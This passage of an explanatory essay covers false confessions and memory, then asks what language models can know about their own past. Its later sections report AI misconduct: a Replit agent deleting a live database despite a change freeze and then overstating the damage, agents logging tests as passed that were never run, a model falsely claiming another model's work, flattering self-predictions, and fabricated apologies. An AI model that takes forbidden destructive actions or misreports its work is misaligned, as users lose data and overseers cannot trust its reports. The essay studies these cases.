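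The pressure was also mild, since the volunteers heard only one criticism of their answers. About half filled in the questionnaires straight afterward and the rest a week later. The two groups' average scores were almost identical, so there is no sign that the criticism lowered general trust in memory, even briefly. Pointed suggestions can have a stronger effect. In 2008, van Bergen and colleagues compared five interrogation techniques, using an accusation about looking at a confidential exam paper. The technique that lowered trust in memory most was suggesting that people might not remember looking because they had memory problems.

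The laboratory results could understate or overstate how much distrust of memory matters in real cases. Long isolation might magnify small differences between people, so that even a slight distrust of memory becomes decisive. It might also affect everyone so strongly that these differences hardly matter, and then a questionnaire filled in beforehand would have predicted very little about the Icelandic suspects.

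Studies of real suspects avoid the artificial setting, but researchers can't be certain who is innocent. Sigurdsson and Gudjonsson tested 509 Icelandic prisoners in the 1990s and found that compliance was related to reporting a false confession, while suggestibility was related specifically to internalized false confessions. That is the pattern the theory predicts. But as Otgaar and colleagues point out, nobody knows which of the reported confessions were false. The prisoners also took the tests after the confessions, and discovering that you had wrongly believed yourself guilty could well leave you less sure of yourself.

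The same timing problem arises when an expert tests a single defendant months after an interrogation. The scores may help show that he is easily led, but they can't show how much he trusted his memory on the night he confessed. Otgaar and colleagues describe a Dutch murder case in which the three experts appointed by an appeal court disagreed on whether measuring the suspect's suggestibility was relevant. Engin Raghip's scores changed with the person testing him, which is a reason for caution even when everyone agrees that measuring suggestibility is relevant.

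No study shows how common memory distrust syndrome is among people who confess falsely. To find out, researchers would need to know both which confessions were false and what each person believed when confessing, and few police forces have had a reason to ask about those beliefs.

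## When it is reasonable to accept someone else's account of what you did

If your sister tells you that you talked in your sleep last night, you will probably believe her, even though you don't remember it. Most people also believe their parents' stories about what they did as babies and their friends' stories about what they did when drunk, and they are usually right to. Peter Reilly, however, was mistaken when he took other people's word for something he couldn't remember doing.

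It can even be reasonable to accept someone's word over your own vivid memory. In *Memory*, a guide for psychiatrists who work with the courts, Commane and Kopelman retell a story by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who described in a memoir how an incendiary bomb fell behind his family's London house during the Blitz. After the book came out, his older brother Michael told him that Sacks had never seen it. They had both been away at boarding school, and Sacks had been enthralled by a letter in which another brother described the fire. Sacks could still picture his father with the pump, and would have sworn to it in court, but he accepted that Michael was right.

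Michael had been at the school with Sacks, had no obvious reason to mislead him, and could explain where his mental image came from. Reilly's questioners also had an explanation, that he had blocked out the killing. Asking how likely each explanation was, and how likely the other person would have been to say the same thing if it were false, helps show why Sacks was right to accept Michael's account and Reilly was wrong to accept his questioners'.

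### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is simplest to write in odds, where a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. For a suspect with no memory of a crime, it looks like this:

odds of guilt = prior odds × weight of the reported evidence × P(no memory if guilty) / P(no memory if innocent)

The prior odds are the odds of his guilt that he would give before hearing any evidence or consulting his memory. The weight of the evidence is how many times more likely he would be to hear about it if he were guilty than if he were innocent. P stands for probability. The fraction at the end, the memory ratio, is how many times more likely he would be to have no memory of the killing if he were guilty than if he were innocent. An innocent man almost certainly has no such memory, so the bottom of the fraction is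 close to 1, and the ratio is roughly the chance that a killer would forget.

Suppose a man puts the odds that he committed a crime at 1 to 99. Detectives then tell him they have found blood in his room, and he treats this as 50 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. The odds rise to 50 to 99, or about a one in three chance that he did it. These numbers are only illustrative, and his answer would change with what he believes about memory and about the police.

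| What the suspect believes | Calculation | Chance he is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| A killer would almost certainly remember | 1/99 × 50 × 0.02 | 1% |
| Killers often black out | 1/99 × 50 × 0.8 | 29% |
| Killers often black out, and the police have his fingerprints too | 1/99 × 50 × 10 × 0.8 | 80% |
| Killers often black out, but the police may be inventing both claims | 1/99 × 2 × 0.8 | 1.6% |

Between the first row and the second, the detectives change only his opinion of how killers' memories work. That multiplies the odds by 40, without any new evidence about the crime. The second claim then leads him, through correct arithmetic, to think he is probably a murderer.

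The last row is much lower because he has only heard detectives say there is blood and fingerprint evidence, and hasn't seen any himself. If the evidence were real, the two claims together would have a weight of 500. But suppose detectives always mention such evidence when they have it and invent it for half the suspects when they don't. A guilty man would then hear both claims every time and an innocent man about half the time, which gives a weight of 2. If detectives invented evidence for only one in ten of the suspects they had none against, the weight still couldn't be more than 10, however damning the supposed evidence was.

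Multiplying 50 by 10 also assumes that the two claims are independent. They aren't if the same detective makes both, because someone willing to invent the blood would probably invent the fingerprints too. Each false claim the detectives made to Michael Crowe should therefore have added little to the one before, but only if he suspected that they might be lying.

Reilly had no such suspicion, and an 18-year-old who believes that the police tell the truth has no reason to discount what they tell him. His reasoning from those beliefs was not especially bad. But the calculation leaves out his evidence against the accusation, which was that he remembered driving home and finding his mother on the floor. If he were guilty, he would have had to forget the killing and also form a false memory of coming home and finding her, which is much less likely than forgetting alone.

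The starting odds are arbitrary, but telling the man in the example that killers black out would multiply his odds by 40 wherever he started. If he had started at 1 to 9, the first row would be 10% and the second 82%. A suspect may also have better grounds for his starting odds than the police have for theirs, since he knows whether he was angry with the victim or had ever thought of hurting her. Questioners can undermine his trust in that knowledge too, as when the theory of a second, bad Michael gave Crowe a reason to ignore what he knew about himself.

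### Judging from a missing memory

People seem to reason in roughly this way without multiplying odds. Mazor, in *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model*, gives the example of a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a powerful smell. She smells nothing and concludes that the shop has none, then sniffs a mandarin to make sure her nose is working. A suspect can make a similar check on his memory by asking whether he remembers the rest of the evening, and Reilly did remember it.

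Mazor also describes experiments in which Strack, Förster and Werth told some people that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, told others the opposite, and then tested everyone's memory of a list of words. People were more likely to say that a word had not been on the list if it was the kind they had been told was easier to remember. Their new belief about memory changed their conclusions about the past, as it does between the first two rows of the table. Mazor argues that people often rely on knowledge of their own minds that they couldn't put into words, so it is not much of an objection that they do no conscious arithmetic.

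Telling someone that everybody forgets things may not be enough to make them accept that they committed a murder. *Memory for nonoccurrences* (Ghetti, 2003) found that people were better at rejecting striking items they had never seen than dull ones. *If It Happened, I Would Remember It* (Ghetti and Alexander, 2004) reports that telling those participants that others had forgotten a great deal made them accept more of the dull items, but made no difference to the striking ones. That may be why Reilly's and Crowe's questioners gave each of them a particular reason for forgetting. The 2004 paper's own study found that people were also readier to reject false events that had supposedly happened recently. That should have helped Reilly, whose questioners were asking about the night before.

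The evidence that people use this rule is mixed. *Metacognition and Memory for Nonoccurrence* reports four experiments that found no sign of it, since how striking people judged an item to be did not predict whether they would reject it. People may use the rule only when differences in memorability are large, and killing your mother would be far more memorable than any item on a laboratory list.

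Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, found that when someone doesn't know of a claim, people infer more firmly that it is false if the claim is important and the person is an expert. You are normally the expert on what you did last night. Much of what Reilly's and Crowe's questioners said amounted to telling them that they were not experts on their own actions.

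Exhaustion may still influence suspects more than inference does. In a survey reported by Gudjonsson, American police officers said interrogations usually last between 1.6 and 4.2 hours. The average for proven false confessions is 16.3 hours. Some of that difference may arise because innocent people tend to keep denying the crime, and detectives keep questioning suspects who do. Exhaustion alone also doesn't explain why Crowe gave the evidence as his reason for thinking he was guilty.

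The two explanations are compatible, however. Nash and Takarangi, in *Reconstructing alcohol-induced memory blackouts*, describe a model by Mazzoni and Kirsch of how people judge an event they can't recall. People first ask whether they would expect to remember the event, and reject it if so. If not, they look for other evidence and accept the event if it seems likely enough. The threshold depends on the circumstances, and a man desperate for the questions to stop may accept an event he thinks is 29% likely.

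### Blackouts

Someone in an alcoholic blackout is awake. According to *The Burden of Alcohol Use*, they can get into a fight, have sex or hold a detailed conversation, but their brain doesn't store a lasting memory of it. A total blackout leaves no memory, while a partial one leaves fragments. In *Sex differences in blackout*, a study of 358 people, 32% had had a total blackout at some time and 55% a partial one.

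A man who blacked out completely would remember nothing whether he hit someone or walked home, so his memory ratio is 1 and his lack of memory is not evidence either way. With prior odds of 1 to 99 and evidence weighted 50, the chance that he is guilty is 34%. That figure depends only on his prior odds and on how far he should trust his accuser. A sober man who is persuaded that killers usually black out is in almost the same position, because this belief raises his ratio to 0.8.

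David, the man who agreed that he must have taken a purse, was right that he couldn't rule it out from memory. But the only evidence against him was that a woman couldn't find her purse after a night of drinking, and people lose purses without anyone stealing them. That evidence deserved very little weight, and he was wrong to conclude from it that he must have taken the purse.

Cope's case was similar, because people don't expect to remember what they did while asleep. His memory ratio for those hours was also about 1, so his conclusion depended on the polygraph and on how likely he was to kill in his sleep. Sleepwalking is fairly common (15% of the people in the blackout study had done it), but very few sleepwalkers kill anyone, and Cope's examiner had told him he didn't think that was possible.

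Friends can also be wrong about what someone did during a blackout. Nash and Takarangi surveyed 280 students, 148 of whom had had a blackout. Of these, 77% had relied on people who were also drunk to find out what happened, and 70% had relied on people who were sober. Twenty-five later discovered that they had not done something they were supposed to have done. Seventeen of them had been confident that they had done it, and five had seemed to remember it. The true numbers are probably higher, since the survey could count only the errors that students had discovered.

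Among students in the survey who had helped somebody reconstruct a blackout, 14% admitted making up details and 7% admitted inventing a whole event. "I just wanted to scare her," one explained. Students who had relied on drunk informants trusted such people more, although these students were more likely to have been misled. Nash and Takarangi suspect that people lower their standards when poor evidence is all they can get.

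According to *Alcohol-Induced Blackout*, some memories come back after a partial blackout, often with a reminder, but none come back after a total one. If a suspect who had a total blackout begins to picture the crime under questioning, the pictures must come from something other than his memory of it. But nobody can check which kind of blackout he had. *Binge Drinking and the Young Brain* points out that no objective test for a blackout exists, so researchers depend on people "to remember not remembering".

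A detective who claims that killers often black out could cite Commane and Kopelman, who report that between 25% and 45% of people charged with homicide say they have no memory of it. That makes the 0.02 in the table look low, and a ratio of 0.3 would raise the first row from 1% to 13%. But the homicide figures include people who were drunk or psychotic, and probably some who were lying. They may also include people like Andrew Evans, whose doctors thought he had amnesia when he had no crime to remember. The ratio should therefore be lower for someone who was sober and well.

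Commane and Kopelman describe memory gaps of a few minutes to an hour after "crimes of passion", unplanned attacks in extreme emotion, usually on a partner. They advise psychiatrists to ask for the last thing the person remembers before a gap and the first thing after it. Those would also be good questions for a suspect to ask himself. Reilly's account of coming home and phoning for help left no obvious gap in which he could have killed his mother and cleaned himself up.

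### Defendants who cannot remember

Courts have had to decide whether to try people who can't remember what they did. Guenter Podola, who was hanged in 1959 for murdering a police officer in London, said at his trial that he had lost his memory of the killing and of his violent arrest. The trial court did not believe him. In *Regina v Podola*, the Court of Criminal Appeal added that even a genuine loss of memory "did not of itself render the appellant insane", so it would not have made him unfit for trial.

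Prosecutors had warned that if amnesia prevented a trial, every drunk or concussed driver would escape one. In a note on *R. v. Podola*, Brown (1960) replied that this assumed every defendant with amnesia was guilty. A concussed driver might have been speeding because he was being threatened by a passenger who then escaped from the wreck. Other people's evidence could show that he was at the wheel, but only he could have told the court about the threat.

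Robert Wilson also lost his memory in a crash. One evening in October 1964, two men stole a yellow Mustang at gunpoint in Washington and held up a pharmacy about twenty minutes later. The police chased the Mustang until it hit a tree. One of the men inside was dead, and the other, Wilson, had a fractured skull and stayed unconscious for three weeks. He never recovered any memory of the robberies, and the government accepted that he wasn't pretending.

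Wilson's memory ratio was 1, since the crash would have erased his memory of that evening whatever he had done. But the other evidence was very strong. A pharmacy employee identified him, and officers found a gun, money and a bottle of the stolen drug around the wreck. He could reasonably have concluded from this evidence, without relying on a detective's word, that he was one of the robbers.

In *Robert Wilson, Appellant, v. United States of America, Appellee* (1968), Judge Wright sent the case back to the trial judge to decide whether Wilson's amnesia had made the trial unfair. The trial judge was to consider whether the defense could reconstruct the events from other sources, how far the government had helped it do so, and whether the prosecution's case ruled out every reasonable theory of innocence. If there was a substantial possibility that Wilson could have proved an alibi or another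 defense without the amnesia, the trial judge should presume that he would have.

Judge Leventhal thought the trial had been fair but voted with Wright. In his view, a court could hold a defendant with no memory responsible, and "a man of conscience" would hold himself responsible too, if there was clear evidence of what he had done. Judge Fahy dissented, comparing the trial to one held in the defendant's absence. Requiring clear evidence seems right for deciding what Wilson did. It is less satisfactory for deciding why he did it because, as Leventhal acknowledged, Wilson's dead companion might have forced him to take part.

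Later courts have also held that amnesia alone does not bar trial. According to *United States v. Swanson*, every court to consider the question had reached that answer, and the Colorado Supreme Court agrees. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit declined to adopt Wright's two-step procedure, according to *Amnesia and Competence to Stand Trial*, but it still considers whether the defense can reconstruct events without the defendant and how strong the government's case is. Reilly and Crowe had no comparable protection during questioning, when they could not inspect the evidence against them.

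Minnesota lets a defendant plead guilty to a crime he can't remember. The practice goes back to a 1961 case in which a man named Norgaard told the court he didn't recall an assault but "had been told what happened by others." In June 2026 the state's supreme court made such pleas harder to obtain. Paul Steichen, who said he had been too drunk to remember, had pleaded guilty to a sexual offense after the prosecutor described the act in a single question and asked whether he understood that this was the evidence. Steichen said yes. In *State of Minnesota vs. Paul James Steichen*, Justice Hennesy (2026) held that the prosecution must at least describe the evidence it would present, so that the judge can decide independently whether the defendant is probably guilty.

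Two justices dissented. They pointed out that Steichen had gone over the evidence with his lawyer, had never claimed to be innocent, and had exchanged a likely sentence of 53 to 74 months in prison for probation. Avoiding prison was a good reason to take the deal, but taking it is no evidence that he committed the crime, since an innocent man with no memory and a strong case against him might make the same choice. The majority's rule makes sense because a defendant who doesn't remember the act can't confirm what the prosecutor tells him about it. On the official plea form in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Court Rules*, the defendant agrees only that the state's evidence would be enough for a jury to convict him, which he can honestly say without remembering anything.

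## What a language model can know about its own past

Robert Wilson lost his memory of the pharmacy robbery when the stolen Mustang hit a tree. A language model has no memory of its training because training doesn't create memories of that kind.

### What training leaves behind

A language model takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It does this with a very large set of numbers called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the first phase of training, software feeds the model an enormous amount of text and has it predict the next token at every point.

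Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris," and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 60%. The usual measure of its error is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, here about 0.51. The software works out whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a tiny distance in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

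The slope is how fast the error rises as that weight increases. Afterward the model might give "Paris" a probability of 61%, which lowers the error to about 0.49. The software repeats this over trillions of words, adjusting the same weights each time.

A pretrained model can continue almost any document. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on dialogues and adjust its weights to favor replies that people or automatic tests rate highly. In the *persona selection model*, Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares the whole process to growing something rather than programming it. Developers can also fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a narrow set of examples. Otherwise the weights normally stay fixed after release, and talking to the model doesn't change them.

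Each weight is therefore the total of many small changes, and you can't recover the changes from the total. Training leaves the model with dispositions, such as a tendency to say "Paris" after certain words or to apologize when someone complains. Models can also recite some passages that appeared very often in their training, so OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* slightly overstates the case when it says that models keep no copies of the text they learn from. But a model that recites a famous speech isn't remembering an occasion when it read the speech, any more than you remember a particular lesson when you recite the alphabet.

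A language model can retain some information about when it learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small model on six successive batches of questions about famous people, with made-up names in place of the real ones. A simple classifier could then distinguish names in the first batch from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, using the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. After extra training on some of the names, the model could also report when it had learned others, with about 80% accuracy. The trace faded but survived 30 further passes through all the batches mixed together. This information is much less than a recollection. You may likewise feel that you learned a word only recently, without remembering where.

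A model can also state facts about its own training because its developers included them in the training text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for such systems, only because someone trained it to. In such cases, a model's knowledge of its training resembles a person's knowledge of their first birthday, which comes entirely from other people.

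### Records

Besides its weights, a model has its context, the text it can read while producing an answer. This includes the conversation so far and any instructions or documents that come with it. When you send a second message, the chat software generally gives the model the whole conversation again, including its first reply, so the model can quote what it told you ten minutes ago. Once the conversation ends, none of this text remains unless someone has saved it.

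In *Memento and Large Language Models* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared this to the condition of Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and depends on notes, Polaroid photographs and tattoos. The model behind ChatGPT could then handle fewer than 2,000 words at once. When Barak asked it for a poem about a World Cup final played after its training ended, it made up the details, but it wrote an accurate poem when he put a summary of the match in its context. Models can now read hundreds of thousands of words at once, but they still depend on what is in the text.

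Companies have since built the note-taking into their products. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can save facts about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser, often keep notes in files. The software around them may also log every command they run. The model has to read these records as a person would read a diary, although people sometimes call them its memory.

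A language model's records of its past can be wrong. An agent may note that the tests passed when it never ran them. Software that shortens a long conversation may turn "we talked about deleting the files" into "deleted the files." If two people share an account, the saved facts about "the user" may describe neither of them. Somebody can also insert text into a conversation as if the model had written it. Any of these could lead a model to admit to something it never did. A log that the software writes automatically is usually better evidence than the model's own summary, because the model doesn't choose what goes into it.

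A person reading an old diary can often check it against memory. A language model can compare one record with another or, like a suspect who cannot remember, assess whether the act is something it would be likely to do. How useful that assessment is depends on how well the model can describe its own dispositions.

### Describing a trained habit

Models can sometimes describe a disposition that nobody has described to them. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning models on examples of a behavior, such as choosing risky gambles over safe ones. According to Lindsey's summary, when they asked a model how it chose between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking."

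In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments on smaller models. In one question, they told the model that they had fine-tuned it to behave in a particular way with lotteries and asked which way it thought that was. They counted every answer from the model trained on risky choices as showing self-awareness. For a model trained to write insecure code, they counted between 82% and 85% of answers, depending on the fine-tuning method. They also trained models to play a game whose aim is to get the other person to say a secret word. Between 56% and 72% of those models' answers revealed the word.

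A model can answer the lottery question from the way it is now, even though the question asks what somebody did to it. Bozoukov and colleagues added one fixed pattern of numbers to the activations of an ordinary model, without changing its weights, and it described itself as risk-loving just as reliably as the fine-tuned one. It was right about its disposition, even though nobody had fine-tuned it.

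A more skeptical reading is that the training made the word "risk" more likely in any answer about gambling, including one about the model itself. Lindsey has this sort of case in mind when he says that a report doesn't count as introspection if it merely translates an internal state directly into words. One result does rule out the cruder explanation that fine-tuned models will admit to anything, since the pattern for risky choices made a model call its code insecure in only about a fifth of answers. The experiments don't settle whether anything more than a shift in vocabulary is involved.

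If a model's self-descriptions come from its present dispositions, they should change when those dispositions do. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this with three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. Fine-tuning a model on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions can make it harmful in general, so that it insults people and gives dangerous advice. The researchers made the models harmful this way, then reversed the change by fine-tuning them on the right answers, and asked them to rate themselves at each stage.

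On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most harmful, the trivia models rated themselves 0.62 after training on wrong answers and 0.14 after a second round of training on right ones. A separate test of their responses gave 0.71 and then 0.43. The self-ratings correctly fell, but they ended much too low, especially in the two smaller models. Part of that gap may come from the test, which counted only the worst of ten responses to each question. The self-rating questions were also all about the present, so the answers don't show whether the models could say, as a reformed thief can, that they used to behave differently.

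### Predicting their own behavior

Fine-tuning of this kind creates one large and unusual tendency, and researchers then ask the model about it. Most accusations concern more ordinary behavior, such as giving in to pressure or breaking a rule in a particular situation. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models know such things about themselves, using nine existing tests of behavior and twelve models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately.

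In one test, a model answers a question correctly, the user pushes back, and the researchers record how often the model abandons its correct answer. This rate varies by school subject, and the model has to predict its own rate for each one. Llama 3.3 predicted 0% for every subject. The other models' average rate ranked the subjects better, with a correlation of 0.37, even though it included no information from Llama.

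These are the average correlations between predicted and actual behavior over all nine tests:

| Who or what the prediction was about | Information given | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| AI agents in general | A description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
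| The other models, each predicting for itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance, so the safest conclusion is that models did no better when the question was about themselves. The result in the last row is harder to dismiss. Averaging what other models said about themselves was a better way to predict what a model would do than asking that model.

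The models' predictions about themselves also tended to be flattering. On the six tests where a high rate meant harmful behavior, they predicted a rate about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Where a high rate was desirable, as on a test of ability, they predicted a higher rate for themselves. These differences show that the models were not just optimistic about AI.

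Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models describe how AI assistants usually behave, which they learn from the text they read. Nothing in pretraining or post-training rewards a model for keeping track of its own habits. When the researchers gave each model a record of its measured behavior in other situations, the correlation rose to 0.19. But Claude Sonnet 4, as an outsider reading the same records, reached 0.28. Saved logs may therefore make a model's account of itself more accurate, but an outsider can use them at least as well.

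Another way to give a model self-knowledge would be to fine-tune it on a record of what it did. When Blandfort and Pawar tried this, the models got better at predicting the recorded behavior, but the training also changed how they behaved, so they had partly learned to describe their earlier behavior.

These findings have limits. Some of the most advanced models behaved so consistently in the tests with tools that there was almost nothing to predict, and a model may behave better if it recognizes a public test. Larger models showed no clear improvement, but the study was too small to rule one out. The result is also compatible with that of Betley and colleagues, because knowing your general tendencies is different from predicting what you will do in a particular case. You can know that you are quick-tempered without knowing which of your coworkers will make you lose your temper. If a log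 records that a model deleted a customer's files, the model would need to be able to predict its behavior in that particular case to judge whether it would have done so, and the evidence that models can do this is poor.

### Recognizing their own words

A model might recognize text it wrote without remembering writing it, as you might recognize your handwriting on a note you had forgotten. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability and fourteen others, and in a pilot its human participants got every question of this type right. Researchers disagree about how well models can do this. Blandfort and Pawar mention two earlier studies in which models recognized their own text more often than chance. But in *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai and three colleagues asked each of ten models whether it had written a given passage, and the models rarely did better than guessing.

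Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as recognition. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain five models were about the next word as they read various replies to the same questions. Each model was least uncertain when the reply was its own. Small models barely showed the effect, and a large model that had only been through pretraining didn't show it either, which makes sense because pretraining never involves a model's own output. Post-trained models seem to use a different mechanism when someone asks them outright whether they wrote a text, so a model could react differently to its own text and still fail to identify it when asked.

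Lindsey's own experiment comes closer to memory. He showed Claude Opus 4.1 an ordinary sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the model's answer himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread." When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident, it usually said it was an accident.

To find out how the model could tell, Lindsey recorded its activations when someone asked it to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that represents bread. He then repeated the test and added this pattern to the activations while the model was reading the sentence, before "bread" appeared as its answer. Now the model tended to say it had meant the word. It even explained why bread had come to mind, although Lindsey had put it there. This looks a good deal like provoked confabulation. In the bread example,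 the model noticed that its explanation was odd and backed away from it, but in another example it gave its reason confidently.

Two controls make the result more convincing. Planting the pattern for a different word didn't have the same effect, and neither did planting the bread pattern after the answer, while the model was processing the question about whether it had meant to say the word. So the model apparently used its earlier activations to determine whether it had been about to say "bread." This is the best evidence that a model can look back at anything other than text. But it can do so only within the current context, and it checks what it was inclined to say rather than what it said. If Lindsey had inserted a word the model was going to choose anyway, this check would have given the wrong answer.

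The ability is also unreliable. In a related experiment, Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that he might plant a thought and asked whether it noticed one. It noticed and named the planted concept about 20% of the time, and never reported one when he had planted nothing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same ability in other companies' models, but only after post-training. A model with only pretraining reported a planted thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. A post-trained version noticed 11% of planted thoughts. When the researchers disabled its mechanism for refusing requests, it noticed 64%, with a few false alarms. Many of its denials may therefore have reflected a trained habit of saying no.

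Lindsey inserted single words. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted longer passages and asked models whether they had written all the text attributed to them. They started from 1,527 trivial choices, such as tea or coffee, and kept only those on which a model gave the same answer across seven wordings. They then inserted text in which the model seemed to favor the other option.

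Claude Opus 4.5 said that between 9% and 35% of these passages weren't its own, depending on the type, and did worst on complete earlier replies. It did not say this about any text it had really written. With stronger hints, it identified up to 95% of one type, which suggests that the lower figures understate what it can do. But warning models in advance also made some of them deny writing text that was theirs.

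Often a model returned to its usual preference without noticing the inserted reply. Opus 4.5 normally prefers wildflower gardens to lawns. After an inserted reply praising a neat lawn, it switched to wildflowers and said, "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued." Someone else had written that first answer, but the model treated it as its own mistake and supplied a motive for it.

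When the models did recognize inserted passages, it was probably mostly by their style. When Wang and colleagues had the passages imitate examples of Opus 4.5's own replies, it flagged 6% of one type and none of the other two. When they rewrote the passages in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 flagged 93%, but DeepSeek V3 flagged almost none in about 2,000 trials.

The results were even less consistent for longer pieces of work. Wang and colleagues showed models the full record of a programming task, sometimes their own and sometimes another model's, and asked who had done it. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini claimed the work more readily when it had succeeded than when it had failed, but Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 sometimes answered correctly but cited stray formatting tags that the testing software had left in the text. Nearly all the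 models did little better than guessing when the question didn't mention that someone might have inserted text.

In one of these trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a successful software repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5. When asked whether it had done the work itself, it answered yes and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

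## How language models respond when told what they did

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, opened a new conversation with ChatGPT and told it that a month earlier it had urged her startup to hire a giraffe, who was very tall and had great hair, as chief executive. She wrote that he had since made no decisions and spent his days stripping leaves from the trees on campus, and that the board wanted an explanation and a formal apology. ChatGPT gave both, saying it had relied too much on "superficial traits" such as charisma and not enough on executive competence or opposable thumbs.

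Shane had never asked the model about a giraffe, and it had no earlier conversation to check. It also apologized for advising her to trade a cow for three beans and for releasing cloned tyrannosaurs in Central Park, where it said it was already using robotic ducks to lead them out.

A person who got these messages would probably play along too, and the remark about thumbs suggests that ChatGPT was doing so. Shane's most useful example is therefore the most ordinary one, in which she accused ChatGPT of telling her to plant radishes too late in the season. It apologized, said it had given her generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised to tailor its advice to radishes in future. A gardener who really had received bad advice couldn't have known that the explanation was invented.

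ChatGPT had some reason to accept that it had given the advice. Chatbots do give bad gardening advice, and few people lie about receiving it. Like a drinker after a total blackout, ChatGPT had no memory that could contradict the claim. But it could have said that it had no record of the conversation. It also had no basis for its account of why it gave the advice, since Shane hadn't suggested a reason.

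Shane considers all such apologies improvisation, in which the model continues whatever the user has started. Models also go along with false statements about the world. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, with requests that relied on false statements, such as a professor asking for papers related to one. The models objected in 65.3% of their replies, and 29.4% of all replies mixed an objection with praise or agreement. Most of the models objected more often when the user simply asked whether the statement was true, so, unlike ChatGPT in the case of the radishes, they had often let a mistake pass that they knew enough to recognize.

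A user can also get a model to invent a past without accusing it of anything. In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, Chen (2026) had users describe an experience from their own lives and ask the model to respond in kind. The model made up personal history in 36% of its replies, including pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup, and in 39% of the reasoning it wrote before replying. The rate was still 22% when its instructions described it as a plain assistant, so role-play doesn't fully explain the stories. Telling the model that it had no past cut the rate from 39% to 1%, while an unrelated instruction made no difference.

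In an earlier attempt, Chen found almost no invented stories, because the users relied on the model for support but didn't invite it to talk about itself. The model invented stories when somebody asked for them, as people do in provoked confabulation. The figures come from one model and from conversations chosen to elicit such stories, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

### Replit and Grok

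In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code for its customers. The agent deleted the app's live database even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. The database held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr, Lemkin's company. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted that it had run commands without permission, ignored his instructions and panicked when its database queries came back empty. "This was a catastrophic failure on my part," it said. "I destroyed months of work in seconds."

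Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database, so the main admission was true. But the agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he couldn't restore an earlier one. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he tried to restore one and succeeded. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback feature that undoes database changes. The agent's phrase "months of work" also looks wrong, since Lemkin had been using Replit for about nine days.

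The agent had therefore admitted to more damage than it had done, and Lemkin might have given up on data he could recover. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, because he would have found out the agent was wrong. Given Masad's confirmation, he presumably meant that the data wasn't gone for good.

The agent's claim that it panicked is harder to check, because a log can show which commands it ran and in what order, but not why it ran them. A programmer who had wiped a database might well say they had panicked, and the agent may have given the motive a person would give. Claude did something similar when it explained why it had praised a neat lawn, although somebody else had written that reply.

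Lemkin also asked the agent to rate the severity of what it had done on a 100-point scale. Sean Goedecke writes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin also had it write a groveling apology to Replit's support staff. Goedecke argues that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a really bad idea. Such requests invite a more dramatic account, but there is no evidence that they produced the false claim about the backups.

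The following month, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When the account came back, users asked Grok what had happened. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* quotes three of its answers. In one, X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. In another, X had suspended it for answers that people had seen as antisemitic. In the third, Grok "was never suspended" and the screenshot showing the suspension was fake.

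Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025). He had an obvious interest in playing down the Gaza explanation, and X gave no official reason, so one of Grok's answers may have been right. But he was surely right that Grok didn't know. A model cannot observe a decision about its account, and Grok would hardly have given several reasons if it had access to the real one.

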